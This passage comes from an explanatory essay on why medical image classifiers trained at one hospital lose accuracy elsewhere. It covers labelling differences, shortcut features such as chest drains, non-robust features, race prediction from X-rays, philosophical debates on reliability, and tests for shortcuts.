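A difference in strictness alone would not explain these low scores. Suppose one hospital calls a heart enlarged when it is wider than 50% of the chest, and another when it is wider than 55%. A classifier that ranks patients by relative heart width will raise some false alarms at the stricter hospital, but its AUC there will still be 1.0. The AUC would fall only if the hospitals disagreed about which of two patients is the better example of the finding, or labeled some patients inconsistently.

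The pattern across findings does not settle the matter either. Compton and colleagues saw a similar contrast between pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and suspected that a network is more likely to use the hospital as a clue when a finding is harder to detect. Shortcuts could therefore also make pneumonia detection transfer worse than detection of an enlarged heart. Cohen and colleagues show that labels differ enough to matter, but they do not separate the effect of labels from the effect of shortcuts for each finding.

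They advise treating a label as belonging to its dataset, for example by calling an output "NIH pneumonia" if the network learned from ChestX-ray14. They also advise against retraining a classifier on a new hospital's data just to raise its score there. The classifier may only learn local labelling habits, and a higher score would not mean that it had become better at finding disease.

### Milder cases and poorer images

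A classifier can also lose points because the new hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. Suppose it separates severe cases from healthy people with an AUC of 0.90, and mild cases with an AUC of 0.70. At a hospital where 80% of the infected patients are severely ill, its overall AUC is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.86$$

If only 20% are severely ill, the AUC drops 12 points to 0.74, even though the classifier uses no shortcut and is no worse on either kind of patient.

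*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021), which followed a COVID-19 classifier in live use, found that disease severity affected its output. The median score was 0.2 for severe cases, 0.1 for mild or moderate ones and 0.0 for people without the disease. The AUC in live use was about 0.70. Comparing this with another classifier's AUC would mean little without knowing how ill each group of patients was.

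Image quality may also differ, and researchers can test its effect using the same patients. Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpedition*, displayed the X-rays of 500 patients on a computer monitor and had a physician photograph them with an iPhone 7, allowing five seconds for each. Some photographs had glare or wavy patterns. The average AUC of ten classifiers was 0.916 on the photographs and 0.924 on the originals, so this loss of quality did little harm. It might do more harm to a classifier that looks for small or faint signs.

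### Tuberculosis, with and without drug resistance

The ten classifiers were the best available entries in a competition based on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. The competition had attracted 94 entries by November 2019. CheXpert has no label for tuberculosis, so none of the classifiers had learned to detect it. Rajpurkar and colleagues instead used the classifiers' output for consolidation, a common sign of tuberculosis. Consolidation is the pale area that appears on an X-ray when something other than air fills part of the lung. On 800 X-rays from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States, the classifiers' average AUCs ranged from 0.815 to 0.893, with a mean of 0.851.

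This result is impressive because both the disease and the hospitals were new to the classifiers, and recognising Stanford's scanners would not easily explain it. But every X-ray in these two datasets was either normal or showed signs of tuberculosis, so a classifier that detected any lung abnormality would do well. A clinic must also tell tuberculosis from pneumonia, cancer and old scars. The test is therefore better evidence that the classifiers detect lung disease than that they detect tuberculosis specifically.

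The same classifiers had an average AUC of 0.897 on 420 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. At the radiologists' specificity, their average sensitivity was higher than the radiologists' for four of five findings, though for fluid in the lungs the difference was only 71.2% to 71.0%. For consolidation, it was slightly lower, at 44.3% against 45.6%. So performance does not always drop much at a new hospital, even between collections where other networks transferred poorly.

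Karki, Kantipudi and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result on a harder task. In *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, they tried to tell from an X-ray whether the usual drugs would work against a patient's tuberculosis. Laboratories find this out by growing the bacteria and testing drugs on them, but not every country can do that on a large scale. The group had earlier reported an AUC of 85% by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the same data for testing. On patients from Belarus, a country left out of training, the AUC was 65%.

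The whole drop of 20 points is not a fair measure of the effect of a new country, because the 85% came from a larger network and a larger dataset. The later experiments allow closer comparisons:

| Country left out | Image given to the network | AUC, countries used in training | AUC, country left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Cropped to the lungs | 73% | 55% |
| Belarus | Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 79% | 65% |
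| Georgia | Not stated | 78% | 52% |

The result for Georgia is close to guessing. Leaving Georgia out of the training data also removed almost half of the patients, so the network had less to learn from.

Several findings suggest that the network relied on shortcuts. A network could identify the country an X-ray came from with about 86% accuracy, and the share of drug-resistant cases varied between countries, partly because each had collected patients to suit its own research. A simpler classifier using only measurements from outside the lungs reached an AUC of 74.5% on the countries used in training and 62.8% in Belarus. The network that saw the lungs scored 65% in Belarus, but the two results are hard to distinguish because, with 236 patients, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

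The classifier may have used a shortcut that also worked in a new country. Tuberculosis occurs mainly in the lungs, so images that don't show them should contain little direct evidence of drug resistance, yet the classifier did better than guessing on such images. Perhaps patients with resistant infections were thinner or in worse general health, or staff in several countries handled them differently. Karki and colleagues did not identify the cause.

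Shortcuts are unlikely to fully explain the poor results, because an X-ray may contain little information about drug resistance. A competition posed the same problem with CT scans, which show the lungs in more detail. Its organisers dropped it after two years of AUCs around 60% and concluded that the images alone were not enough. If they are right, even an ideal classifier would score poorly in Belarus, and the 79% in the countries used for training is the surprising figure. Also training the network to locate the damaged parts of the lung raised its AUC in Belarus only to 68%.

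### Do better internal scores mean better external ones?

Even if classifiers lose accuracy at a new hospital, their internal scores would still be a useful guide if the classifiers that do best at the original hospital also do best elsewhere. Recht and colleagues found this pattern on their rebuilt ImageNet test. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined how general it is, using more than 3,000 trained classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to modern networks.

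They plotted each classifier's external accuracy against its internal accuracy after stretching both scales with the probit function, written Φ<sup>−1</sup>. This function converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these scales the classifiers lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{external accuracy}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{internal accuracy}) + b$$

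With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, for example, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on data from its original source would have 91.9% on data from a new source, and one with 84.1% would have 75.8%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 classifiers on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite photographs from later years. Training on more data or for longer moved a classifier along the line but not off it.

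Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Each image is a list of *d* numbers, and the two classes form two round clouds of points with spread *σ*. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor *α* and their spread by a factor *γ*, and their centres also move by an amount *β* in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, with internal accuracy *A* and external accuracy *A′*, they prove that with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

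$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as *d* grows, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. The random movement then hardly affects its answers. The proof depends on the change being unrelated to the classifier, and Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A shortcut creates a similar problem without anyone intending it. If a classifier relies on the look of one hospital's images, a move to another hospital changes that look.

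Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides that Teney and colleagues used, fits this explanation. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between internal accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital. Classifiers with 95% internal accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging ten training runs of each did not remove the spread. The internal score was almost useless for choosing a classifier, as one would expect if the training procedure was underspecified.

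Across the ten CheXpert classifiers, average internal AUC for five findings accounted for 78% of the variation in tuberculosis scores, but internal AUC for consolidation, the output that Rajpurkar and colleagues used, accounted for only 1.1%. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten classifiers and all of them were very good.

More recent work has found that classifiers with higher internal accuracy can do better on another hospital's images overall but worse on most of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays to say whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 across all these images, but −0.60 across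 55,000 of them (77%), where classifiers with better internal scores tended to do worse.

Two classifiers and 1,000 invented patients show how both can be true:

| | Classifier A (better at home) | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right among 770 patients | 600 | 610 |
| Right among the other 230 | 200 | 150 |
| Total right | 800 | 760 |

Classifier A is better overall because of its large lead among the 230, although it is slightly worse for most patients.

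Salaudeen and colleagues found the 55,000 images with a program that searched for a subset with as negative a correlation as possible. To guard against a chance result, they chose the images using some of the classifiers and calculated the correlation using others. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the images and was near zero in the images that classifiers most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation. Patients with abnormal pleura, the membranes around the lungs, were more common in the selected images. For Camelyon17, the search found subsets with a negative correlation that contained about 27% of one hospital's images and 41% of another's.

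They take these subsets as a sign that the better classifiers rely more on shortcuts. But differences in labelling could produce the same pattern. If MIMIC-CXR used "no finding" differently for some kinds of patient, a classifier that had learned more exactly how the training collections use the label would disagree with MIMIC-CXR's labels more often. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make internal and external accuracy negatively correlated.

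The choice of classifiers and test data also affects whether the line appears. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared a more varied set of classifiers and found other patterns in some real datasets, according to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many benchmarks that show a neat line are poor tests for shortcuts. If a shortcut predicts the label equally well in the new data, a classifier that learns to use it better will improve on both tests, and the line will look the same as if the classifier had become better at recognising the disease.

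## Must a classifier use the features people had in mind?

If an unintended feature predicts a disease equally well at every hospital, it is hard to say what is wrong with using it. The intended solution is only the rule the designers had in mind, and designers can overlook useful information. Whether a classifier that uses such a feature has learned the problem depends on what "learned" means. Two invented classifiers help separate the possible meanings.

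Two classifiers estimate the chance that a patient has lung cancer from a chest X-ray. One infers the patient's approximate age from the image and gives older patients higher estimates. The other responds to a faint pattern in the lungs that is more common in patients with cancer but no radiologist can see.

Doctors also take age into account, with good reason. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is four times as common in people with lung cancer as in people without it. If 2% of 75-year-old patients have the cancer, the odds are 1 to 49 before anyone sees the shadow and 4 to 49 afterwards, which is a chance of about 7.5%. If only 0.1% of 45-year-olds have it, the same shadow means a chance of about 0.4%. A program that ignored age would give both patients the same estimate and be badly wrong for at least one of them.

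### Four meanings of "learned"

| A classifier has learned the problem if... | It uses the patient's age | It uses a sign no radiologist can see |
|---|---|---|
| it predicts accurately for patients from the same source | Yes | Yes |
| its accuracy survives the changes that matter in use | Yes, where age and the disease stay linked | Depends on the sign |
| it relies on features that the disease causes | No | Yes, if the disease causes the sign |
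| it grasps the task as an expert does | Yes, if it weighs age as a doctor would | No |

An ordinary test set directly measures only one of these, accurate prediction for patients from the same source. That standard is so permissive that a rule based on a metal token counts as having learned to detect the disease, as long as technicians keep placing the token in the same way.

Requiring accuracy to survive changes excludes the token rule, but somebody has to decide which changes matter. Suppose 80% of patients with lung cancer and 45% of other patients are over 65. A rule that uses only age then has an AUC of 0.675. At a clinic that sees only people over 65, its AUC drops to 0.5 because everyone gets the same estimate. That estimate may still be correct for the group, so the drop does not show that using age was a mistake. Conversely, a classifier that detects chest drains can do well at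 many hospitals, so the relevant changes have to include a switch from treated to untreated patients.

Defining the right features as those the disease causes is closest to the everyday idea of recognising a disease by its signs. Taken literally, this definition wrongly excludes age, since cancer does not make people older. It also wrongly includes chest drains, since a collapsed lung causes a doctor to insert one. The definition works better if it also allows causes of the disease and leaves out effects that arise only through diagnosis or treatment. Correlated biomarkers remain a problem, since one mutation can predict another without either causing the other. Labelled images show only which features and diagnoses occur together, so no number of them can establish by themselves that the disease causes a feature.

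A radiologist can do more than give the right diagnosis. She can point to the sign she relied on, notice that an image is too poor to judge, and withdraw a diagnosis after learning that the shadow was a shirt button. A hospital might want a program to do all of this. But if learning the problem required these abilities, a classifier that used a real but unknown sign of cancer would count as having learned the problem only once radiologists discovered the sign, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

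Experiments since 2019 have shown that ordinary image collections contain many features that networks can use and people cannot see, so the disagreement about invisible signs matters.

### Pictures that look mislabelled

A developer can often make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these small changes alter features that do predict the label. Many had previously treated the errors as flaws caused by quirks of the training data or by the huge number of pixels.

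They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *g* scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging small change *δ* that the rules allow:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] \geq \rho \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

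Here *ρ* and *γ* are positive numbers. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps to classify ordinary pictures, but someone who knows the network can make it indicate the wrong label with a tiny change to the picture. Standard training favors features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not favor ears and tails over a non-robust feature that predicts equally well.

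To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then chose a wrong class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and recorded the wrong class as its label. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

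In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might become a cat and every cat a ship. They repeated both versions on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
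| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is the most informative result, although it is the lowest for CIFAR-10. When every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. A network that relied on visible features would therefore score near zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The new network must have got its correct answers from features that the small alterations had added.

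The random version is less strict. Its visible features are almost unrelated to the new labels, but the alterations may add faint traces of the new class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that these traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

Some adversarial examples don't depend on a useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that, when used to train a new network, did not help it classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network. So the fact that a classifier is easy to fool does not show that it has found a hidden feature. Showing that requires a test like the one above, in which the hidden features have to predict the labels of new pictures.

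### The same experiment on medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a set of public collections of small medical images. They used the random version, so a little visible information may again have leaked through. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

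Networks trained only on the seemingly mislabelled images scored well above chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images to discourage it from using non-robust features. They then tested the networks on normal images and on images with added noise, blur, changed contrast and other damage.

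| Task and training | Normal images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Discouraging the non-robust features lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on normal images but raised them by 21 to 33 points on damaged ones, so neither kind of training is better in general. A laboratory that always prepares and scans its slides in the same way might prefer training that allows these features, while a program for many laboratories would probably need training that discourages them.

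Pneumonia was an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on damaged X-rays. The network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them. So a feature that someone can reverse with a carefully designed change to an image may still work under the kinds of damage that occur in hospitals.

All the images were only 32 pixels wide, too small to show much of what a pathologist or radiologist would look for, and the damage was artificial. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any network on damaged images. Training on them might have reduced the losses without making the networks give up the non-robust features.

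### Recorded race in an X-ray

Non-robust features are easy to destroy, but other features that experts cannot see persist from one hospital to the next. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) used three large American collections of chest X-rays to train networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally cannot do. When they tested each network on the collections it had not trained on, the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

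Race in these records is a social category, so the networks must have used something in the images that goes with it. Gichoya and colleagues tried a series of explanations:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55.
- The diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65.
- Among X-rays with no recorded disease, the networks still scored between 0.91 and 0.95.
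- Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95.

The information was spread across the image. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks also kept much of their performance when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray. Noise and blur lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.80.

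Differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the result, since the networks also succeeded on patients from elsewhere. Gichoya and colleagues add that, in two of the collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same procedures. A combination of many small differences might explain the result, but they could not identify one.

These networks had learned to predict race, but a disease classifier might not use it, just as Bender and colleagues' balanced network hardly used the device. If it did, and made more errors for one group as a result, a radiologist checking its answers could not see this in the image. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend measuring errors separately by race, sex and age, because removing the information from the images seems close to impossible.

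The study also shows that a feature can be invisible to experts and still be reliable. A rule that classifiers use only signs people can see would exclude both the fragile features of tissue slides and the much more stable ones that reveal race, but it would still allow a metal token.

### Signal, noise or artefact

A hospital would want to know where an invisible feature comes from before relying on it. In the debate over Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, critics suspected that non-robust features were random noise that the networks had memorised, while defenders took them for real patterns in the world. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues for a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the thing it measures.

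An artefact can be highly informative, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it until its origin is known. Because of the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who knew no physics might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

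Whether an artefact is useful also depends on the purpose. Engineers often represent a signal as a sum of smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum rises above the true value just beside the jump, an overshoot called the Gibbs phenomenon. Buckner notes that in a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help to time the beats, but anyone who used its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

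The same could happen with an X-ray. Suppose a machine's software sharpens edges, which leaves a thin halo around any dense lump in the lung, too faint for people to notice. The halo would predict lumps accurately, and the lump would help cause it. But the halo would vanish after a software update. A developer who knew where it came from could use it and retest the classifier before each update, while one who knew only the test score would have no warning that an update could make the classifier fail.

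Some of the features a classifier uses may be real patterns that people cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner concludes that researchers cannot dismiss features just because people can't see them, or accept them just because they predict well.

Eric Wallace questioned whether the experiment revealed features of the world. He objected that the labels of the altered pictures came from a network trained on correct labels, so the second network may only have picked up what the first had learned. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only non-robust features could have passed that information on. The reply supports the claim that such features predict labels, but it does not settle where they come from.

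Buckner connects this to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two statements imply different colours after *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define green as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", so calling "grue" an artificial combination does not solve the problem.

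A classifier can have its own version of grue, such as a rule that uses the lesion on images from today's scanners and the background on images from later scanner models. No image from today's scanners is evidence against this rule. Nobody would write it, but a network that had learned to use the token would also fit all the data so far and fail later.

Goodman thought that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so the features that seem natural to us are often ones that helped our ancestors make good predictions. That gives some reason to trust features people find natural. But our sense of similarity did not evolve for reading X-rays, and Quine expected mature sciences to replace everyday similarity with whatever their best theories required. Buckner infers that features we find unnatural may also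 support good predictions, and that we need to test each one.

One test Buckner suggests is triangulation, which means training several different kinds of network and checking whether they find the same feature. Agreement makes it less likely that the feature comes from one network's design, though all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. Another test is to intervene. Buckner used to cycle regularly through a German forest where flickering sunlight brought on a visual migraine. The migraine predicted perfectly that he was in the forest, but curing it would not have changed the forest. Researchers could similarly check whether a suspected sign of disease changes when the disease does, for example as treatment succeeds.

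### Is reliability enough?

A doctor might reply that patients care about right answers, whatever features they come from. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effect, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a theory of how the disease spread seemed to require it, until trials showed that it was unnecessary.

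In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a view of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. Roughly, a person can be justified in believing a program's answer if the program is reliably right, even if nobody can follow how it reached that answer. They conclude that opaque programs are less of a problem for medical knowledge than many scholars think.

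On this view, a classifier's use of age or a sign people can't see is not a problem in itself. But the claim that the classifier is reliable needs evidence, and often the main evidence is the held-out score. Citing its reliability to show that it will work on patients from elsewhere therefore assumes what is in doubt.

Doctors trusted aspirin because it relieved pain in the kinds of people who would go on taking it. The equivalent evidence for a classifier is a trial in the clinics that will use it, on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A score on stored images is weaker, especially if many of those images show the results of earlier treatment.

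Even accurate predictions can be dangerous when someone acts on them. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The association was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

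In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments convincing but stress that justifying a belief is different from justifying an action based on it. A patient who is about to lose a breast may reasonably want more than a program's record of success. Durán and Jongsma discuss a related worry in *Response to our reviewers*, that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

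The reliability view is right that a useful classifier does not have to rely on the features its designers had in mind. But unfamiliar features need more evidence than familiar ones. Radiologists know from long experience that fluid in the lungs looks much the same on most machines, and they know when it may look different. Nobody has that experience with a sign that only a network can detect, so tests have to show whether and when it changes from one machine to another.

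### Chest drains as a calibration problem

A classifier can also use a feature correctly for its training patients and still give wrong answers in the clinic. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, from September 2026, explains shortcuts this way. A classifier is calibrated if its estimates match the outcomes, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of disease have it. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier within each group it can recognise. If 75% of training patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung and only 25% of those without a drain do, the classifier will learn to start from a high estimate for patients with a drain and a low estimate for those without.

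The proposed remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts its estimates, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Let *π<sub>g</sub>* be the prevalence in a patient's group and *π*\* a reference prevalence shared by all groups. In terms of odds, the adjustment is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

For example, two patients might each have an estimate of 60% (odds of 1.5), with a reference prevalence of 50%. The adjustment divides the odds by three for the patient with a drain, lowering the estimate to 33%, and multiplies them by three for the patient without one, raising it to 82%. The second patient reached 60% from a low starting estimate, so the image itself must have contained stronger evidence of disease.

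The study tested this on X-rays from CheXpert, fitting the adjustment to labelled images. On a test of ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one, the adjustment raised the network's AUC from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73. On the reverse test, where the ill patients had drains and the healthy patients did not, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. After the adjustment, a network that responded only to drains would have scored near 0.5 on both tests, so this one had also learned something else that separated ill patients from healthy ones. The test set had only 100 images, though the results were averaged over ten training runs.

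The same adjustment would do harm if applied to age. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and an image contains no evidence for or against it apart from the patient's age. With a reference prevalence of 10%, the adjustment would give every such patient a 10% chance of having the disease, which is half the true figure for older patients and twice the true figure for younger ones. The formula does not distinguish a chest drain from age, so someone has to know that the difference between age groups will still exist in the clinic, and that the link between drains and collapsed lungs will not help with undiagnosed patients.

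The method also requires knowing each patient's group when the classifier is in use. It can therefore be used for a drain or the patient's age, which staff can record, but not for a feature that nobody has identified.

### What scientists understand through a model

Some philosophers ask instead whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand a disease. This question is about the scientists' understanding, and the model itself need not understand anything.

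Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of evidence linking a model to the real world, which Sullivan calls "link uncertainty", is a greater obstacle to understanding than opacity. Sullivan's example is a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin lie on a board, and any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind moves to an empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though each coin needs only 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. Anyone can follow the rule, but it shows only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers also need evidence that its residents move for this reason.

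Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin growths, and the link is strong because dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which weakens its link to the causes of disease.

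The third network used photographs from dating websites to predict whether people were gay or straight. Its AUC for men was 0.91 when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people posed, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so Sullivan judges the link to be very weak.

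The skin example may be weaker than it looks. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance matters, but that does not show that a particular network uses it. Winkler and colleagues found that surgical ink strongly affected the answers of another skin classifier. Schelling's rule is also easier to connect to the world because he wrote it down, whereas researchers may have to learn more about how a neural network works before they know which feature they need evidence about.

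Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the account because Schelling invented his rule, whereas a trained network has found associations in real data and so already has an empirical connection to its subject. Sullivan draws a similar contrast in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to other critics, which describes machine learning models as driven by data rather than by a theory or hypothesis. Jensen argues that scientists instead lack knowledge of the causes behind the associations, and calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Jensen also thinks Sullivan overstates how much these models explain.

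Jensen proposes treating classifiers as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not its cause. A table of tides based only on past tides is an example. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare classifiers to phenomenological models, and argue on that basis that building them depends little on the theories of the field in which they are used.

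The networks that predict race fit Jensen's description well. Their success at other hospitals is good evidence of a real association, and nobody knows the mechanism. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues fits less well, because part of the association it found was between pneumonia and two particular hospitals. Researchers have to establish that an association between a feature and a disease exists outside the network's original data before they ask what mechanism explains it.

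## Which further tests show what a classifier has learned?

To tell apart rules that earn the same test score, researchers have to change which patients they test the classifier on, what the images show, what the network learns to predict, or what data it trains on. Such a test is informative only if some possible result would count against the claim that the classifier recognises the disease.

### Scores within groups

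The easiest test uses images the developers already have. They split the diseased cases into those with and without a suspected clue, such as a chest drain, and measure sensitivity in each group. A classifier that relies on signs of the disease itself should detect about the same share of cases in both groups.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial marks to chest X-rays and trained networks to detect a collapsed lung. In one version, a small square appeared in the same place on every training image of a collapsed lung and on no others. The resulting network detected every collapsed lung in the test images that had the square and none in those that lacked it, a gap of 100 percentage points in detection rate.

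A smaller gap is harder to interpret. Boland and colleagues also tested a network trained on unmarked images, so it could not have learned the marks as a shortcut. Its gap was 2 points for the square, but 13 points when the mark was faint noise spread over the whole X-ray. In a similar experiment on photographs of skin growths, the gap for noise was 41 points. The noise probably hid fine texture that the network needed. A gap between groups can therefore mean that one group's images are harder to read, and this may also be true of X-rays from patients without a chest drain.

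Developers can also score each disease separately. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT, recognised none of 432 collapsed lungs. If a test set covers many findings and most of the correct answers are "no", a model can miss every case of one disease and still have a respectable overall accuracy.

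This test needs enough cases in each group. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 19 points for a sensitivity measured on 50 cases. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Developers can also compare only those groups that somebody has recorded.

### What the suspected clue can do alone

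Another test is to predict the label from the suspected confounder without using the image. If this baseline scores as well as the classifier, the classifier's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the confounder. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Badgeley and colleagues predicted hip fractures from details of how the hospital had handled the X-ray, with an AUC of 0.89.

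A classifier can match the baseline's score without using the confounder, because different rules can produce the same score. It therefore helps to compare their mistakes. In the invented example of the metal token, the two rules had equal scores but got almost entirely different images wrong. A classifier is much more likely to be using the confounder if it fails on the same patients as the baseline than if it only has the same score.

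A classifier that beats the baseline may still rely on the confounder, combining it with real signs of disease or with another confounder that the baseline left out.

### Hiding the diseased region

A classifier that detects a lung disease from signs in the lungs should fail when the lungs are hidden. Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported high scores for recognising COVID-19 in X-rays pooled from several public collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2021), in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on the remaining edges. The results were similar to those from whole images. Maguolo and Nanni concluded that several of the usual ways of testing such classifiers were unfair, because networks could do well by learning patterns unrelated to the disease.

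This experiment tests the dataset, showing that the edges of the images contained enough information to predict the label. A network trained on whole images might still have used the lungs. To test a particular classifier, researchers have to leave it unchanged and hide the region only in the test images.

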